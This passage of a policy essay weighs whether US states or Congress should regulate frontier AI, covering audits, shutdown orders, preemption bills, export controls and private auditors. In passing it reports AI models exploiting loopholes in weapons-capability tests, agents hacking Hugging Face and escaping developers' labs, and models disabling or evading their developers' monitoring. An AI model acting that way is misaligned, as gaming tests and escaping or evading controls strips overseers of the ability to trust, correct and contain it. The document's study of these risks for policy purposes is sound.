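Illinois's audit requirement would probably pass the test. It applies equally to developers in Chicago and San Francisco. If a yearly audit costs $400,000, the reported price of one METR investigation, every company that has to pay for it would spend less than 0.1% of its revenue. In return, the state gets independent evidence that a developer follows its own safety framework. A company can't easily separate its business in other states from the audited part, but customers there lose nothing from the audit.

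A challenger would have a stronger case against the combined cost of many different audits. If each of the 50 states required its own audit at that price, a developer would pay $20 million a year, or 4% of revenue for a company just over the threshold. States could weaken this argument in advance by accepting one another's audits.

A shutdown order is much riskier. Suppose California learned that a Texas company's model was helping people build weapons. An order to stop offering the model to Californians would resemble the pork ban, because the company could keep selling elsewhere. But the order would give Californians little protection, since an attacker in Nevada could still use the model against them.

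A California order to stop running the model everywhere would protect Californians better but would be harder to defend in court. It would take the model away from businesses in the 49 other states, whose governments may have wanted to keep it. The Texas company could not comply by serving its Californian customers separately or by leaving California. Courts have historically used the balancing test against state safety rules that disrupted trucks and trains passing through, and they might see disruption to a model that thousands of businesses depend on as similar.

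California would have a better argument against a company in San Francisco, because it would be regulating people and decisions inside the state. In either case, a judge would be far more likely to accept a nationwide interruption if AI agents were already attacking hospitals than if a regulator merely distrusted a company's tests. A law that limited orders to documented emergencies, made them expire after a few days and gave the company a quick hearing would have a better chance in court than one that granted an open-ended power.

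### What Congress has tried

Congress could end most of these arguments by passing a law. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down part of a California law on the sale of pork because Congress had expressly barred states from adding their own rules for slaughterhouses. No such ban was at issue in the pork case California won in 2023.

#### The moratorium of 2025

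In 2025, Republicans in Congress proposed banning state AI regulation for ten years. They later revised the proposal so that only states that did not regulate AI would qualify for certain broadband and AI subsidies. A final compromise would have cut the period to five years and exempted some laws, including those protecting children and country musicians. The compromise collapsed when Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing to remove the whole provision, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*.

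The Senate voted 99–1 on July 1 to remove the moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, during a 27-hour session on the budget. Senators then passed the rest of the bill 51–50, as Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* recounts. The moratorium was easy for governors and attorneys general of both parties to oppose because it would have replaced state rules with almost nothing.

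#### The House draft of June 2026

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft from June 2026, offered the states' supporters more in return. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote it. The draft would stop states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would get $100 million a year and oversee frontier developers.

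Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). State attorneys general could still enforce the new federal standards. The draft's transparency rules draw heavily on SB 53, in some places almost word for word.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the proposed federal framework the best that anyone has put forward for frontier safety. He argues that the states can't match the federal government's staff, money or experience in writing technical rules. In Illinois, for example, auditors may compete for developers' business by being the least demanding, and the law gives officials no clear power to write rules to prevent this. The federal center could license auditors, set minimum requirements for their work and revoke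 licenses.

Federal officials could also set a minimum quality for safety frameworks. Bullock points to xAI, which complies with SB 53 by publishing a short, general framework. *The Great American AI Act discussion draft* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", while the state laws let each company decide how much risk to accept. The draft would also have federal agencies work with allied governments on common technical standards, which California can pursue only through weaker agreements.

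Bullock nevertheless opposes the draft as written, because it would displace too many state laws. "Development" includes training a model, changing its weights and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. He expects courts to look at what a state law does in practice, so a legislature couldn't save a rule on training by presenting it as a condition of sale. He lists the three frontier laws, a Texas AI law and Colorado's new AI law among the laws the draft would almost certainly displace. It might also displace some laws protecting children from chatbots, if companies could comply only by training their models differently.

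The greater loss would be laws that states have not passed yet. For three years, the June draft would block California's proposals for testing during training and a cap on recursive self-improvement, because both would regulate development. An emergency power to shut down a model already in use might still be allowed, because the draft exempts "post-deployment activities".

The federal replacement also has gaps. An auditor could find a developer's precautions inadequate, but it is unclear whether the developer would have to improve them. The replacement would protect employees who report violations of federal law, but not those who report serious dangers that are legal. Much would depend on the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, has been skeptical of AI safety concerns.

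#### Later proposals

After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, legislators from both parties proposed letting the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems that could cause "catastrophic harm" (Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*). A federal shutdown order would avoid the Commerce Clause problem that a state order faces, because Congress can regulate interstate commerce.

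Unlike the earlier House and Senate drafts, revised proposals and an outline for a SAFE AI Act in November would have let states keep stronger rules. Illinois, for example, could keep requiring a yearly audit even if the federal law did not. Developers would still face the differences between states that they want Congress to remove, but the federal rules would protect people in states without a frontier law.

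### The new Congress in January 2027

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Their committee chairs will decide which AI bills get hearings and votes, so a simple ban on state regulation has little chance. A law that sets national minimums and lets states set stricter rules is more likely to advance, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of both houses.

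The new majority may also be divided over preemption. Trahan accepted it in exchange for federal oversight, while the House Democrats' AI commission said her draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". The president would almost certainly veto Matsui's bill to repeal the executive order. Democrats could have more influence through the annual spending bills that keep the government open. They could use one to bar the Commerce Department from withholding broadband money over state AI laws.

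Until a bill becomes law, the task force can still sue and Commerce can publish its list. Even a friendly Congress could not protect state laws permanently, because a later one could override them with an ordinary statute. It would not need the method Congress used on California's car waivers.

### The export controls on Anthropic's models

The federal government has taken a frontier model away from the public, which no state has done. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict sending sensitive technology abroad, to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. The controls also covered Mythos, a related model whose hacking ability had alarmed officials since April.

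The order formally applied to foreigners, including those in the United States, but Bullock writes that Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 from everyone, presumably because it couldn't check each user's nationality. Shortly before, the White House had set up a voluntary program, led by the National Security Agency, to test models' hacking abilities before release. The export controls were compulsory and took effect without a new law.

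Commentators disagreed about whether the security flaw behind the decision was serious enough to justify it. Bullock objected to the method, saying that officials had improvised with powers not designed for AI models, that the legal basis was questionable, and that Anthropic had no regular procedure for contesting the decision. He argued that Congress should replace such decisions with a licensing or oversight system that has written rules.

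The government later removed the controls. California law gave the state no say in either decision, although Anthropic has its headquarters in San Francisco.

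## How far the climate record applies to frontier AI

Climate agreements between states can do some good even if they leave out most of the world, because every ton of carbon dioxide kept out of the air slightly reduces warming. Partial participation protects less against frontier AI risks, because if four developers follow a safety rule, a fifth that doesn't could still cause a catastrophe.

Even so, a rule that covers only some developers can lower the chance of a catastrophe, provided the others don't respond by taking more risk.

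### When a rule covers only some developers

An example with invented numbers shows how much coverage matters. Suppose five developers each independently have a 2% chance of causing a severe incident in a given year. The chance that none of them causes one is 0.98⁵, or 90.4%, so the chance of at least one incident is 9.6%. Now suppose a safety rule halves the risk at every developer it covers.

| Invented scenario | Calculation | Chance of at least one incident in a year |
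|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1 − 0.98^5 | 9.6% |
| The rule covers all five | 1 − 0.99^5 | 4.9% |
| The rule covers three, and the other two stay at 2% | 1 − 0.99^3 × 0.98^2 | 6.8% |
| The rule covers three, and the other two rise to 4% | 1 − 0.99^3 × 0.96^2 | 10.6% |

A rule that covers three of the five developers achieves about three fifths of the possible reduction in risk, much as it would for emissions from five equally polluting factories. But if the other two developers double their risk, perhaps because they see a chance to overtake rivals that have slowed down, total risk is higher than it would be with no rule. This happens once their risk passes about 3.5% each.

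Developers under the rule might relax their safeguards too. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, notes that Anthropic's proposals let a developer lower its required safeguards if a rival reaches a dangerous capability without them. California's SB 53 might not prevent this, because it holds a company to its own framework, which could allow this.

Developers are also unlikely to be equally risky. Suppose four careful companies each carry a 0.5% risk and a reckless one carries 8%, for a combined risk of 9.8%. Halving the careful companies' risk lowers the total to 8.9%, while halving the reckless company's risk lowers it to 5.9%. A carbon regulator can look up which factory emits most, but nobody has comparable figures for AI developers, so a state could easily cover the wrong ones.

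Uncertainty about a danger also discourages cooperation. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to contribute jointly to avert a climate disaster. When they did not know how much the group needed to contribute or how bad the disaster would be, contributions collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate. AI developers disagree about which capabilities would be catastrophic, so they may be reluctant to cooperate for the same reason.

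Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud companies and government agencies would say in advance what they would do in particular emergencies. A company might state what evidence would make it shut down a model, and post a bond that it would lose if it failed to act. A state could require such plans from companies under its jurisdiction without limiting how they train models.

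### Few companies, but movable computers

A carbon regulator has to deal with many refineries, factories and fuel suppliers. But according to CSIS, only a handful of companies have the computing power, expertise and money to keep advancing frontier AI. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy researcher Dean Ball argues that governments can oversee so few companies without first becoming much larger. Several of these companies are based in California, which gives the state more direct power over frontier AI than any climate network had over global emissions.

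Unlike a refinery, which is fixed in place, an AI developer can rent computers in another state or country. Moving the computers does little to help a developer escape current state laws, but a strict limit on training would give it more reason to move its headquarters and staff as well.

AI regulators also have less time to learn from mistakes. C40 took about nine years to tie its standards for member cities more closely to emission cuts. Mengesha argues that the potential severity of AI incidents and the short time to respond could make this kind of learning undesirable or impossible.

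### What a regulator can measure

A factory's emissions can be estimated from the fuel it burns, and a verifier can compare the estimate with fuel bills. No similar calculation shows whether a model can help someone build a weapon, and models sometimes exploit loopholes in tests for this ability, as Bengio and colleagues note.

Activity inside a laboratory is even harder to observe. OpenAI announced that its models had hacked Hugging Face. Within days, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes, according to Constantin. OpenAI then asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. It wanted developers to monitor for behavior that could get past another company's security and expose confidential information. That requirement would not cover an agent that disabled only its developer's own monitoring, but OpenAI also asked for stronger protections against models that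 evade internal controls.

The EU may already have some power over models that companies keep in-house. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that companies can't assume such models fall outside the EU's AI Act.

Ball would regulate the company instead of each model. Developers change their models almost weekly, and thresholds based on the original training run missed some of the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from later training. Company-wide rules could also cover internal models and research practices. They would help states regulate capable models that fall below their computing threshold, but a state would still need a way to decide which companies to cover.

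### Whether developers have moved or withheld products

In August 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill that would have required safety testing and safeguards. The company claimed that businesses would leave the state if the bill passed (Fortune, 2024). Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, called this a "tired argument" (The Decoder). He said leaving would make no sense because the bill applied to any company doing business in California (PYMNTS, *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*).

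Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so no company had to decide whether to leave California. No frontier developer appears to have moved because of SB 53. OpenAI, which opposed both bills, kept its headquarters in San Francisco. This is weak evidence about how companies would react to a strict law, because complying with SB 53 costs them little. In October 2026, Anthropic told Newsom that the state should be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*).

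The evidence from Europe is better, though it concerns delayed or withheld products rather than companies moving away. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization unrelated to San José's GovAI Coalition, examined 375 releases of language models by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between June 2018 and May 2026. Its paper, *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in Britain. Meta did so most often, delaying or withholding about 26% of its releases in the EU.

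The researchers tentatively blamed regulation for 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases they found. Most of these seemed to result from data protection law, especially its rules on training with personal data. There was no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any.

The delays rarely kept the best model from Europeans. People in the EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it was the highest-ranked model, but software developers there could use the model from the start. In the first five months of 2026, the companies did not delay or withhold any public release in the EU or Britain.

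These findings predate the EU's power to enforce its rules for general-purpose models. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines (Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). After the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission does not appear to have announced a recall. If it ordered one, companies' reactions would be much better evidence about leakage than their reactions to SB 53 have been.

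Rules can also attract companies if the alternative is less predictable. Toma (2026) reports in *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty* that Austria hoped to bring leading AI laboratories to the EU after federal action disrupted Anthropic's business. Toma doubts that stable rules are enough to make up for Europe's dependence on American computing power.

### Chinese and open-weight models

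State laws have the least power over Chinese developers that publish their models' weights, and may not even apply to them. The three models that CSIS listed above the states' computing threshold in May 2026 were Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5, all American.

A lower threshold would solve only part of the problem. A Michigan bill would cover models that cost more than $5 million to train if their developer had spent over $100 million on models in the previous year. CSIS thinks the provision may be aimed at DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reportedly cost about $6 million. But Michigan would have the same trouble as Illinois in collecting a fine abroad.

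A state can regulate these models through the local businesses that offer or use them. It could require a cloud company in Chicago to test a Chinese model before offering it to customers, or bar a hospital from using one for certain tasks. SB 53 does neither, because its duties apply only to developers. If someone downloads the weights and runs the model privately, the state can act only against that user. Ball notes that people who have the weights can often remove a model's safeguards with little computing power, and that developers often can't monitor how others use it.

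Chinese AI models are attractive to some European companies. Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen into its product-management software, and the Estonian company Floxy cut its costs by about 92% by switching to DeepSeek, according to *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). By early August, about 190 organizations had signed an EU code on labeling AI-generated content, but no Chinese model developer had. The article warns that developers that comply with Europe's rules may face Chinese restrictions on exporting their most advanced models.

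A state can still gain time by regulating frontier models. Ball calls these models a "preview" of capabilities that many more people will soon have. If California learned that a new model could design a dangerous virus, hospitals and laboratories could prepare before an open-weight model matched it. The warning would be less useful if Chinese developers caught up quickly, and almost useless if they built such a model first.

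### The case for acting through states

Supporters of state action mainly cite market access, closeness to the companies and speed. Wiener's reply to OpenAI relies on market access, which also led carmakers to follow California's rules. Market access works better for enforcing a safety framework than a shutdown order, because a company could obey the order in California and keep running the model elsewhere.

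Because the companies are nearby, California can act directly against the managers and staff who make the decisions. But a major local employer can also put pressure on the state, and Wiener's argument doesn't remove that pressure, because a company that moves takes jobs and tax revenue with it.

The argument that states can act faster has become more urgent because some researchers fear that AI could begin to design its own successors as early as summer 2027. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) argues that states may be the "best bet for fast, decisive action" because Congress might not act within months and the executive branch is unpredictable. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in the paper, thinks people underestimate how quickly Congress can act. In California, governor-elect Xavier Becerra said on November 19 that he would work with the legislature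 from January to carry out the recommendations in Newsom's report.

States have a mixed record on speed. SB 53 took effect about three months after Newsom signed it, but a cap on AI research that followed the Illinois audits' timetable could come too late.

CSIS makes a different argument, that states are testing policies Congress can use. The June 2026 House draft draws on SB 53 and borrows a system of independent verification from Virginia and Connecticut. In the Carnegie report, Ziosi and colleagues also expect California's experience to help governments that don't copy its law, because many of them will want incident reports and evidence of testing.

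So far, however, states have mostly tested disclosure, so Congress can learn from California how to write a publication rule but not yet how to stop a dangerous model. CSIS describes how legislators dropped stronger provisions, including a full shutdown requirement in SB 1047 and a ban on releasing high-risk models in an early version of New York's RAISE Act.

### The case for leaving frontier AI to national governments

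Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, made the case to Congress against state action in September 2025. In *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* (2025), he argues that threats such as AI-assisted bioweapons make frontier models a matter for the national government alone. He also says a company can't afford a separate, possibly months-long training run for each state's rules. One large state could therefore decide which model all Americans get, including those who can't vote there.

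His objection is weak against a duty to publish but much stronger against California's proposed cap on self-improving AI, which could delay useful models for the whole country. However, people in Texas also have no vote on the risks a company in San Francisco takes. Federal rules would address both complaints if Congress passed them.

Frazier, like Perault and Ramaswamy of a16z, would let states regulate the use of AI but not its development. Ball, who does not support a central regulator, thinks even well-designed rules on use are insufficient. If agents escape during a test, for example, the harm occurs before any customer has used the model.

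The federal government also has secret information that states lack. Because of security concerns, it asked OpenAI in June 2026 to release GPT-5.6 gradually and approved access one customer at a time (Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). California could not easily judge whether a customer had links to a foreign intelligence service, or whether a model's answer about a weapon went beyond what enemies already knew.

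Supporters of state laws can reply that secret knowledge helps little if the government doesn't act on it. CSIS points out that Anthropic itself decided to withhold Mythos from the public in April, and that another company might have chosen differently. A state doesn't need intelligence reports to check whether a company follows its published framework, though it would need federal help to judge the most sensitive tests.

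Diplomacy is the hardest problem for states. Frazier cites Alexander Hamilton's complaint that separate state policies undermined the young country's trade and diplomacy. China would have little reason to restrain its developers in return for a promise from California, which can't bind the US military or a company operating only in Texas. The international systems for reporting disease outbreaks and nuclear accidents, which Mengesha takes as models, are agreements between national governments. States could still try out inspection methods and reporting forms for a future treaty.

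### Private auditors as an alternative

Private auditors can work across borders more easily than officials can. A developer could hire one organization to inspect its offices in San Francisco and London under ordinary contracts, while a California regulator has no authority in Britain.

Ball's proposal shows how a government might encourage this. Developers could choose to submit to private bodies that a government authorizes and oversees. Developers that met a higher standard of care would be protected from some lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misused their models. Several bodies would compete on cost and methods, with safeguards to stop them from competing to be the most lenient. The bodies could also pass safety information between rival developers, who might break antitrust law by sharing it directly.

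*Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked for outside evaluators and an antitrust waiver so that companies can coordinate on safety. Ball, who now works at OpenAI, made his proposal before he joined.

The AI auditing profession is still small, and the California Assembly called it a "nascent industry" in its analysis of an earlier version of SB 53. An auditor without legal powers sees only what the company agrees to show. CSIS reports that the best of the AI companies SaferAI has rated on risk management scored only 34%. Checking a company only against its own practices would therefore not achieve much.

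The protection from lawsuits that Ball would offer developers for joining is also harder to extend across borders than the auditors' work. American law on injuries and damages is mostly state law, so protection granted by California might not stop a lawsuit under Texas law. Congress could offer protection nationwide, but a developer in Beijing that doesn't fear American lawsuits would still have little reason to join.
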